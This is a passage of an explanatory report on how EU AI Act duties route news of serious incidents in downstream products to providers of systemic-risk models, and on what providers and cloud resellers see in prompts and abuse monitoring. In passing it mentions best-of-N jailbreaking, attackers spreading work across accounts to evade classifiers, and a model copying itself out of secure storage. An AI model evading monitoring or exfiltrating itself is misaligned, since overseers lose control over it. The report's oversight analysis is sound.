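# How providers of systemic-risk AI models learn of serious incidents in downstream products in the EU

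## The supply chain of a general-purpose model and the duty to report serious incidents

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents, such as a death, to the European Commission. Many of their customers are software businesses that build the model into their own products and sell them on. When such a product harms somebody, the first to learn of it is a patient, a relative or an employee, at the other end of a chain of contracts from the company that made the model. That company may be the last to find out, or may never find out.

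The Act has separate rules for models and for systems. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks and fits into many different applications. An AI system is the working software that turns an input into text, a recommendation, a prediction or a decision. A large language model on its own is a model, but it becomes part of a system when a developer adds a screen, a set of instructions and a user account. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the distinction matters for safety because every system inherits the capabilities its model acquired in training, and because one model serves many purposes, nobody can see those capabilities from any single application. Similarly, a flaw in a model might show up as one odd failure in each of fifty products, and only somebody who heard about all fifty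 would recognise it as one flaw.

### The parties

The model provider develops a general-purpose model, or has another company develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A business can buy access to the model from the provider or from a cloud reseller, meaning a cloud company that offers another company's model to its customers.

The Act does not define resellers, although supplying a model commercially counts as "making available on the market". The nearest defined term, "distributor", covers only companies that make an AI *system* available, according to the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

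A downstream provider builds an AI system on a model. The legal definition includes a company that builds on its own model, such as a model provider running its own chatbot, but when the model comes from another company, news of harm has to pass between the two companies to reach the model provider. Some customers, known as downstream modifiers, also change the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data). The Act does not define this term. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises Commission guidelines under which a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the change takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Even then, its obligations cover only the modification.

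The deployer and the affected person are at the end of the chain. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that uses an AI system in its own work. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer. An affected person is anyone the system's output has an effect on, such as a patient, a job applicant or the chatbot's user. Some of them will never have seen the software. The Act applies to affected persons in the EU but does not define the term.

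### Which models count as systemic-risk

Only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. The Act defines these models by their "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations such as one addition or multiplication).

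A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models.

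Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (September 2025), a law firm's analysis, found that "only a few" models met the systemic-risk criteria. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral among the makers of the systemic-risk and other foundation models that the new rules would cover. The products that other companies build on the systemic-risk models are far more numerous, and no public register links each product to its model.

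### The duty and the definition

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them". The report must go "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the original wording. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended much of the Act in July 2026 but did not change that paragraph.

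Article 3(49) supplies the meaning of "serious incident". It is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption in the running of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

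The word "indirectly" widens the definition considerably. It covers harm that results when a nurse follows a wrong suggestion, as well as harm from a machine acting by itself. It does not cover a near miss, which could have become a serious incident but caused none of the four harms. Small harms do not add up to a serious incident either. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the EU's rules with California's by Gomez and colleagues, which found no duty to report near misses and no mechanism for combining related incidents that each fall below the threshold. The odd failures in the fifty products might therefore produce no report, even if all fifty companies acted properly.

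The definition in one article concerns an AI system, while the duty in the other falls on the provider of a model. A model provider must therefore report on events in products that it did not build, does not run and may not be able to identify. The definition also covers any AI system, whether or not the Act classes it as high-risk. The European Commission (2025) quoted the same definition in draft guidance on the separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, so a single death can be a serious incident under both the system provider's duty and the model provider's. If the product is not high-risk, the model provider must still report, but the company that built the product has no matching duty.

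### The Code of Practice and its deadlines

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) is a voluntary code that independent experts wrote and that model providers can sign to show that they meet the Act. It gives signatories two days to send an initial report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

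All four periods start when the signatory becomes aware of *its model's involvement* in the incident, not when the harm occurs. A provider that reads about a death in a newspaper, without learning that the software involved ran on its own model, faces no deadline. But a signatory must also report when it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm.

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to keep track of serious incidents as well as report them. A company that never asks its customers about accidents never starts the clock for reporting them, but if it makes no effort to find out about them, it could still breach the duty to keep track. Signatories to the Code also promise to search police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell downstream providers, modifiers and users about any direct channels for reporting. That last promise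 would make little sense if incidents in other companies' products did not count. It is less clear how hard a provider must look. Latham & Watkins list the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered, which gives providers some leeway.

The five-day category includes the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) and a model copying itself out of secure storage. Neither event necessarily involves an AI system harming anybody, and cybersecurity breaches are not among the four harms in Article 3(49). The Code's glossary gives the Act's definition priority wherever the two conflict. A signatory would report stolen weights under the Code, but it is debatable whether Article 55 alone would require a non-signatory to report them before the theft had led to any harm.

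An initial report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, any evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The final report must analyze the root causes, including the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Providers may record gaps in what they know. The drafters, Samwald and colleagues, warn in a recital that the relevant information "is often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a signatory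 learns of an incident, and conclude that tracking has to begin before an incident occurs.

### When the duty began and who enforces it

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have a transition period until 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so the duty may not yet cover a product that still runs on a model from 2024.

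For the first year, the Commission could not compel providers to comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), published just before the change, reported that the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. The AI Office began enforcement on that date, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists among its powers demanding documents and gaining access to models to evaluate them. Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that have not signed the Code are subject to the same powers. They are not bound by the Code's reporting deadlines, but they must show the Commission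 another adequate way of complying.

### One firm, two products

In a hypothetical case, a software firm buys access to a systemic-risk model through a cloud reseller early in 2028. The firm has no account with the model provider and does not alter the model. It writes instructions for the model, connects the model to its own software and sells two products built this way.

One product is an assistant for emergency call centres, which listens to a call and suggests how urgent it is. It is a high-risk AI system because Annex III of the Act lists systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching ambulances. The rules for the uses in that annex apply from 2 December 2027, so the case begins in 2028. The other product is a wellbeing chatbot that the firm sells to the public as an app for stress and poor sleep. We assume that it is not high-risk.

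In March 2029, when both products have been on sale for some months, a man calls an ambulance with chest pain. The assistant suggests a low priority, the dispatcher accepts the suggestion, the ambulance comes late and the man dies. In the same week a woman who has talked to the chatbot every night for a month stops taking a prescribed medicine and ends up in hospital. On the first day the knowledge lies like this:

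| Party | The emergency call | The wellbeing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person or family | Know about the call, the wait and the death; probably do not know that software ranked the call | Knows what the chatbot wrote; does not know whose model produced it |
| Deployer | The call centre has the recording, the suggested priority, the dispatcher's decision and the arrival time; knows the product but perhaps not the model | None, since the woman uses the app privately |
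| Software firm (downstream provider) | Knows the model, the version and its own instructions; does not know that anyone has died | Holds the conversations; does not know about the hospital |
| Cloud reseller | Sees an account with traffic and bills; does not know that emergency calls pass through it | Sees the same account and cannot tell the two products apart |
| Model provider | Knows that the reseller sells its model; has not heard of the firm, the product or the death | Has not heard of the app or the woman |

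The rows for the reseller and the model provider are assumptions, because what each can see depends on the service and the contract. The doctors who treat the woman know more about her injury than anyone listed in the table, but they have no particular reason to ask about an app.

The information needed for an initial report is scattered across different organisations. The call centre could supply the dates, the victim and most of the chain of events, but only the firm can readily name the model. The model provider has to write the report but has no information to put in it. Nobody has yet established that the model's suggestion made any difference to the man's death.

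Suppose the man dies on 1 March. The call centre finishes an internal review on 20 April and asks the firm for an explanation. By 5 May the firm has traced the suggestion to the model, and on 2 June, after its lawyers have read the file, it writes to the model provider. The ten days begin that day, so a report that reaches the AI Office on 12 June is on time, 103 days after the death. For the woman in hospital, the 15 days have not begun, and they will not begin unless someone connects her illness with the app.

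## What the AI Act requires each party to tell the others

In the emergency-call example, the model provider learns of the death only if the call centre tells the software firm, which then tells the model provider directly or through the cloud reseller. The AI Act requires model providers to pass documentation down this chain, and it requires companies that use or make high-risk systems to report problems. But the required reports go only to the downstream provider and the national authorities, and no article obliges anyone to tell the model provider.

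### Documentation that goes down the chain

Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the provider's acceptable use policy, the model's architecture and licence, the format and maximum length of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. All downstream providers are entitled to the documentation, whether or not their products are high-risk. The provider of an openly licensed model is exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

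Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on a hypothetical recruitment system that uses another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. They found that Annex XII covers only part of what the model provider must document for the AI Office and national authorities under Annex XI. The bank would not receive, for example, the detailed account of the training process or the reasons for the main design choices. The researchers were concerned with how the bank could prove compliance, but a firm that knows little about the model will also struggle after an incident to tell whether a bad output came from the model or from its own instructions, and so whether the model provider needs to know.

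The information listed in Annex XII does not include an address for reporting incidents. The duty to provide the documentation also does not give the model provider a list of its downstream providers. The model provider can presumably comply by publishing the documentation on its website, where a reseller's customer can read it without the model provider learning that customer's name.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) spelled out a similar duty for whole AI systems. When a company turns another company's system into a high-risk one, for example by changing its purpose, Article 25(2) now requires the original provider to inform the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The new provider has no duty to report back, although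 it is well placed to see how the system fails in its new use.

### Reports that go up the chain

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives reasons for information to pass up to the model provider as well. Downstream providers and deployers know more about how people use a product, while the model provider usually has more expertise and resources. Some risks appear only after a developer has connected the model to particular tools in a particular setting, so the model provider cannot foresee them all. Yet some faults are easier to fix once, in the model, than separately in every product, so downstream providers and deployers need to tell the model provider about the failures they see.

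Article 26(5) requires a deployer, an organisation that uses a high-risk system, to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform "first the provider", and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

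In Article 26(5), "the provider" probably means only the provider of the high-risk system, because the article refers to monitoring under Article 72, which concerns only those providers. The term could also be read to include the model provider, since the definition in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act covers companies that develop general-purpose models as well as companies that develop systems.

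Article 72 requires those providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform for as long as they are in use, to check that they still comply with the Act. The data may come from deployers or other sources. A flaw in the model might well show up first in this data, but the downstream provider has no duty to tell the model's provider. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. It could add a line to the template about notifying the model's provider, but use of the template is voluntary.

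Under Article 73, the downstream provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it happened. It must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, while injuries fall under the EU's device rules. After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If it corrects or withdraws the product, Article 20 requires it to inform its distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and its authorised representative, but not the supplier of the model.

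The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes these as the most comprehensive reporting obligations under Article 73, and all of them require reports to the authorities. The European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 does not connect them with the model provider's own duty under Article 55(1)(c), which it expressly leaves aside, as the law firm Freshfields also points out.

The problem does not arise when the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the high-risk system. In most such cases, a new paragraph, Article 75(1a), requires the company to report serious incidents directly to the AI Office.

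### The written agreement under Article 25(4)

Article 25(4) comes closest to regulating the relationship between the downstream provider and the company that supplies the model. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of anything built into it must specify in a written agreement "the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance". The paragraph originally listed AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, and the Digital Omnibus on AI added "AI model", which removes any doubt that models are covered. Suppliers that publish tools or components other than general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence do not need an agreement. The Omnibus also made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

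The agreement's stated purpose is to enable the downstream provider to "fully comply" with its own obligations under the Act. On its face, then, it covers what the supplier must give the downstream provider, and a downstream provider that never tells the supplier about an accident does not breach it.

The supplier would arguably learn of some incidents anyway, because the agreement must help the downstream provider meet its obligations, including the duty to investigate serious incidents. A firm investigating a death, for example, may need to ask why the model ranked chest pain as a low priority, and it can hardly do so without describing what happened. But the supplier would not hear from a firm that blames its own instructions and asks for no help, or from one whose lawyers advise it to say nothing.

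Article 25(4) neither requires nor forbids a duty to report incidents to the model provider, so the parties can also write one into their agreement. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms, but Punzi and colleagues note that it has not yet published any. The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, which could also recommend that incidents be reported to model providers.

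If a downstream provider buys access from a cloud reseller, the "third party that supplies" the model is arguably the reseller, and the model provider may not be a party to the agreement. The new fines apply to "providers and operators". A company that only resells access to a model may be neither, because the Act's definition of a distributor covers systems, not models.

### When the duties start

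The duties that apply to models came into force well before the duties that apply to high-risk systems:

| Duty | Who informs whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, Article 53(1)(b) | Model provider informs downstream providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Serious incidents involving systemic-risk models, Article 55(1)(c) | Model provider informs the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
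| Written agreement, Article 25(4) | Supplier assists the downstream provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Risks and serious incidents, Article 26(5) | Deployer informs the downstream provider and the national authority | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring, Article 72 | Downstream provider collects data from deployers and other sources | 2 August 2026 on paper; probably as for Article 26(5) in effect |
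| Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, Article 73 | Downstream provider informs the national authority | 2 August 2026 on paper; probably as for Article 26(5) in effect |

The December 2027 date applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and emergency calls. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

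Articles 72 and 73 apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 25 and 26, but it does not mention Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. However, these two articles bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Section 1. Until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk, so no provider is bound by either article. Providers would also have little to check when monitoring their systems under Article 72, because the requirements they must check against are in Section 2.

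Parts of the Omnibus suggest that the legislators saw Articles 72 and 73 as part of the postponed package, although they did not postpone the two articles by name. The guidance on monitoring plans is due only three months before the Annex III date. The Omnibus also moves machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must carry the content of Articles 72 and 73 over into machinery law by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council explain that this date keeps machinery in step with the other high-risk rules.

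For 16 months in the case of Annex III systems, and two years in the case of regulated products, the Commission can therefore fine a model provider for failing to report a death that nobody downstream has a duty under the Act to report to anyone. As of December 2026, four months have passed. A hospital or a software company may still have to report the death under another law.

For some products the period will last much longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. Under a recital, the date of the first sale determines whether all later copies of the same type and model are exempt. A company could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years with no duty to monitor it or report accidents. If the system is for public authorities, its provider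 and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The article does not settle whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one is a significant design change. This matters a great deal for products built on general-purpose models, because model providers often release new versions.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Signatories of the Code of Practice have made further promises. Three of the measures that Samwald and colleagues drafted concern information from other companies' products, and some of the wording is much firmer than the rest.

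Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after a model's release. A signatory that sells or uses its own products built on its model must monitor the model inside them. For everything else, it must "take into account" a list of 11 example methods but does not have to adopt any particular one. The list includes user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, regular talks with affected groups, monitoring of public forums and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. The monitoring is meant to check whether the model's systemic risks are still acceptable, not to catch individual accidents such as a misjudged ambulance call, which may have no bearing on those risks.

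In Measure 9.1, signatories promise to search outside sources and to announce reporting channels. The promise to search is firmer. Signatories "will review" those sources, whereas they only "will consider" the methods in Measure 3.5, and they need to announce direct reporting channels only "if available". The measure does not plainly require a company without such a channel to open one.

Under Measure 10.1, a signatory must be ready to give the AI Office a detailed description of how its model is integrated into AI systems, "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". This description could be the closest thing to an overview of downstream products. But a signatory does not have to ask its customers what they have built, and one that sells mainly through resellers may have little to describe. According to a recital, cooperation with downstream companies "may involve" agreements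 to share information, but the recital does not require anyone to sign one.

It is also debatable how much protection a signatory gains by following these measures. A recital of the Digital Omnibus on AI states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although Gardhouse and colleagues write that compliance with the Code creates one. The Code's opening section also says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory that did the bare minimum under Measure 9.1 might therefore still breach Article 55.

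### Whether the deadlines reward not looking

The Code's deadlines start when a signatory becomes aware of an incident, so it can put off a report indefinitely by not finding out. It has an incentive to do so, because every report commits it to an investigation and regular updates, and draws the attention of a regulator that can fine it. Read literally, the three measures do little to change this. The signatory must consider monitoring methods, announce a reporting channel if it has one, and describe the integrations it already knows about. The Code's glossary also does not define awareness, so it is unclear whether an unread complaint in a support queue or a warning from an automated filter would start the deadline.

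Article 73's outer time limits run from the moment when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the deployer's knowledge counts, a downstream provider gains no time when its customer stays silent. But the phrase may cover only cases in which the deployer cannot reach the provider and has to report the incident itself. The Code has no comparable provision, so a downstream provider's knowledge does not start the model provider's time limits.

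The argument for a duty to look for serious incidents starts with the Act's requirement to keep track of them, which a company cannot do if it deliberately avoids hearing about them. Commitment 9 of the Code, which contains Measure 9.1, also obliges signatories to set up and fund suitable processes. The requirement to review outside sources is not qualified by "if available". The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* concludes that the commitment goes "well beyond ad-hoc reporting".

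The usual methods of interpreting EU law support the same conclusion. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies them to a neighbouring part of the Code, Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It uses the wording, context and purpose of the text, and the principle of *effet utile*, under which a rule should have practical effect. A reporting duty that a company could avoid by staying ignorant would have very little practical effect. The AI Office also seems to expect signatories to look for incidents. At a meeting with them on 17 July 2026, it presented ways in which analysing a model's use after deployment can support monitoring, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, though a presentation is not a legal position.

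The more convincing reading is that companies have a duty to look for incidents, but this is a duty to make a reasonable effort, not to find every incident. The AI Office could act against a company that had no process for finding incidents, but it would have a much weaker case against one that searched the news every week and missed a single death. Companies still have some incentive to search less thoroughly, because they would then have fewer incidents to report and the Code does not say how thorough a search must be. The AI Office can at least inspect what a signatory chose to do, because Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their processes and key decisions. Companies also have their own reasons to want to know about incidents, since they can fix a fault before more people are harmed, and the drafters record that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

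### The two products under these rules

The firm in the example started building in early 2028, after the Annex III rules took effect, so the full set of duties covers its emergency-call assistant. When the call centre finishes its review on 20 April 2029 and concludes that the software's suggestion contributed to the death, it must immediately inform the firm and then the market surveillance authority. The firm has until 30 April to send its own report, which may be incomplete. It does not trace the suggestion to the model until 5 May, and it writes to the model provider on 2 June. By then the authority has known about the death for at least 33 days. The firm has met its deadline under Article 73, and the Act did not require it to write to the provider.

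The model provider might have learned of the incident earlier if the firm had asked for technical help in its investigation, but the firm's written agreement is with the reseller, so the request would have gone to the reseller first. If the firm had launched the same assistant in November 2027 and not changed its design, neither the firm nor the call centre would have had any reporting duty under the Act in March 2029, but the model provider's duty would have been the same.

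The upward duties do not apply to the wellbeing chatbot. The app is not high-risk, which rules out Articles 25(4), 72 and 73, and the woman uses it privately, so there is no deployer to report under Article 26(5). Article 53(1)(b) gives the firm access to the model's documentation, including the acceptable use policy, but the Act does not require the firm to tell anyone if it later learns that she went to hospital. The model provider must still report her illness if it becomes aware of its model's involvement, but it has to rely on the Code's Measure 9.1 to find out. A journalist might write about the case, or the firm might find and use a reporting channel on the model provider's website. The woman could use the channel too, but she would have to know whose model the app runs on, and the Act requires the firm to make clear to her only that she is talking to an AI system.

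## What a model provider can see in its own products, its API and cloud resellers' services

A model provider may have the relevant conversation on its own servers even if its customers tell it nothing. Each time the emergency-call assistant ranks a call, it sends the caller's words and the firm's instructions to the model. The model runs on the model provider's computers or a cloud reseller's, depending on how the firm bought access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells through all the main routes, and what it can see differs greatly between them.

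### Who holds the data on each route

When people use the model provider's own app, the provider runs the whole service. It has the user's account, the conversation, any ratings the user gives and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message). Anthropic stores prompts and outputs from its consumer plans, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

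Businesses usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests. A request to the model provider's direct API contains the system prompt, the user's message and normally the earlier conversation. Requests and outputs also show how the model uses tools. If the model can look up ambulances in a database, for example, its output specifies the lookup, the business's software runs it, and the next request includes the result. The model provider therefore receives almost everything the model reads and writes. It knows which business holds the account, but not who is typing, unless the business includes a name or an identifier. Ratings and complaints go to the business, because it runs the app.

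On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts the models. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic has no access to customers' inputs or outputs in this arrangement, with an exception for its most capable models. AWS does not currently use the exception. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores all prompts and outputs of Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may review them, but sends none to Anthropic. It does not store the prompts or outputs of Claude Opus 4.8.

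For three days in June 2026, Anthropic had much more access to customers' data on Amazon Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use Claude Fable 5 only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Anthropic then had the model withdrawn because of a US export-control directive. AWS has since dropped the condition, and the old data-sharing setting no longer shares anything.

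It is less clear what Anthropic can see on Google Cloud. Google requires customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, and offers a setting that sends them in real time. But Anthropic states on its help page that retained data "stays in GCP" (Google Cloud). One of these statements may be out of date, as AWS's rule changed within months.

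Anthropic runs Claude itself in Microsoft Foundry, even on Microsoft's computers. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic reviews the content its safety systems flag and keeps classifier scores, identifiers and billing data on its own systems. In contrast, Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in Foundry and says that prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI.

For Claude, the information is divided like this:

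| Information | Claude app | Direct API | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud, run by Google | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Anthropic | Anthropic and the business | The business; AWS stores them for Fable models | The business; Google stores them for Fable and Mythos models; Anthropic if sharing is on | Anthropic and the business |
| System prompt | Anthropic, which writes it | As for prompts | As for prompts | As for prompts | As for prompts |
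| Tool calls and their results | Anthropic | As for prompts | As for prompts | As for prompts | As for prompts |
| Account identity | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Microsoft; Anthropic has identifiers |
| End user's identity | Anthropic, from the account | The business | The business | The business | The business |
| User feedback | Anthropic | The business | The business | The business | The business |
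| Human review of flagged content | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS, for Fable models | Google; perhaps Anthropic if sharing is on | Anthropic |

The entries on end users and feedback follow from who runs the app. Agreements to delete data immediately would change several of the others.

Whether Anthropic can read a cloud customer's prompts may depend on which of the cloud company's Claude services the customer uses. AWS customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles stored data as it does on its direct API. Google Cloud likewise has one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages.

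Some customers avoid the services where Anthropic sees more, for reasons that have little to do with safety. Claude in Foundry has no European data zone, so customers cannot confine processing to the EU. InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow the use of Claude through Foundry for this reason.

Resellers can warn a model provider about harmful content without sharing the conversation. Anthropic (2024) told customers in its terms for Google's cloud service that it received usage data, such as traffic volume, but none of their content. An undated copy of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock also mentions notifications "if harmful content is submitted". Such a notice might prompt Anthropic to ask questions, but it could not show that a suggestion had delayed an ambulance. AWS's current description of abuse detection does not mention such notices.

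Even a company that sells its own model through its own cloud may keep very few of its customers' prompts. For most of its own models, Google logs a prompt only when a classifier finds something suspicious, and stores it for up to 90 days. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

### How abuse monitoring works

Abuse monitoring is the main system companies already have for finding harmful conversations. It starts with classifiers, programs that score text for signs of a particular problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Fast classifiers check inputs and outputs while the model is answering and can block a reply. Slower classifiers then examine flagged conversations more thoroughly, and other programs periodically search stored logs for problems the first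 check missed.

The later layers need stored data because some attacks cannot be detected from a single request. One example from Anthropic is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Each variation could look odd but harmless. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) adds that sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts.

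People review a small part of what the classifiers flag. Anthropic's staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A few approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, the automated systems have flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes stored conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. For Fable 5, it keeps flagged material for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

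If the reviewers suspect a violation, the company can act against the account. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes how AWS emails the account's registered address to ask how the customer uses the service. AWS may suspend customers that break the rules or do not answer. The account belongs to the software firm, not to the person who typed the prompt, so suspending it could shut down both the call-centre assistant and the wellbeing app.

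On Bedrock, AWS runs all these steps. It stores only classifier-flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models but all traffic for Claude Fable. Microsoft does the equivalent for OpenAI's models in Foundry, and its human reviewers for models deployed in the European Economic Area are based there. For Claude in Foundry, Anthropic reviews the flagged content. Google shares the work with the model provider for other companies' models that it designates "Advanced AI", which include Claude Fable and several of OpenAI's GPT models. Both companies run automated tools on the logs, and Google's employees contact the customer. Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* also requires partners that resell these models to impose equivalent terms on their own customers, so the monitoring can cover a longer chain of sellers.

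All of this mainly serves to catch customers who break the rules. Anthropic's list of signals for its enterprise customers includes attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and stolen passwords. An assistant that ranks a heart attack as a low priority breaks no usage policy, and its output looks ordinary. The woman's conversation about stopping her medicine is more likely to trigger a classifier, if the company that hosts the model runs one for medical advice. But on Bedrock the flag would go to AWS, which would most likely email the firm.

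### Analysing usage without reading conversations

A different method looks for patterns across many conversations without anyone reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in December 2024 with a system called Clio. A language model first extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as its topic and language. Clio then groups conversations with similar content, and a model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details. Finally, Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. It discards groups with too few users or conversations, since these could identify someone.

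Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were generating spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together the conversations revealed a coordinated operation. The same approach could in principle find the flaw that causes one odd failure in each of fifty products, if the model provider has the logs of all fifty. It would probably not find the man's death, because one unusual call forms no group, or a group so small that the privacy rule removes it.

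By 2026, Anthropic was also using the method to study business traffic on its direct API for its reports on AI in the economy. Google has a narrower technique for a version of Gemini 4 with looser cybersecurity restrictions. Google turns the logs into "anonymized shingles" and analyses patterns of use. In text analysis, shingles are short, overlapping runs of words or characters that a program can compare to find near-identical prompts.

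Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026. Under this system, Anthropic's programs scan logs that can stay in storage the customer controls, and they send warnings directly to the customer's staff. No Anthropic employee has to review them. This may well catch more misuse than monitoring without stored logs, but a bank, for example, could deal with a warning without Anthropic's staff learning what had happened.

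### What the laboratories' misuse reports found

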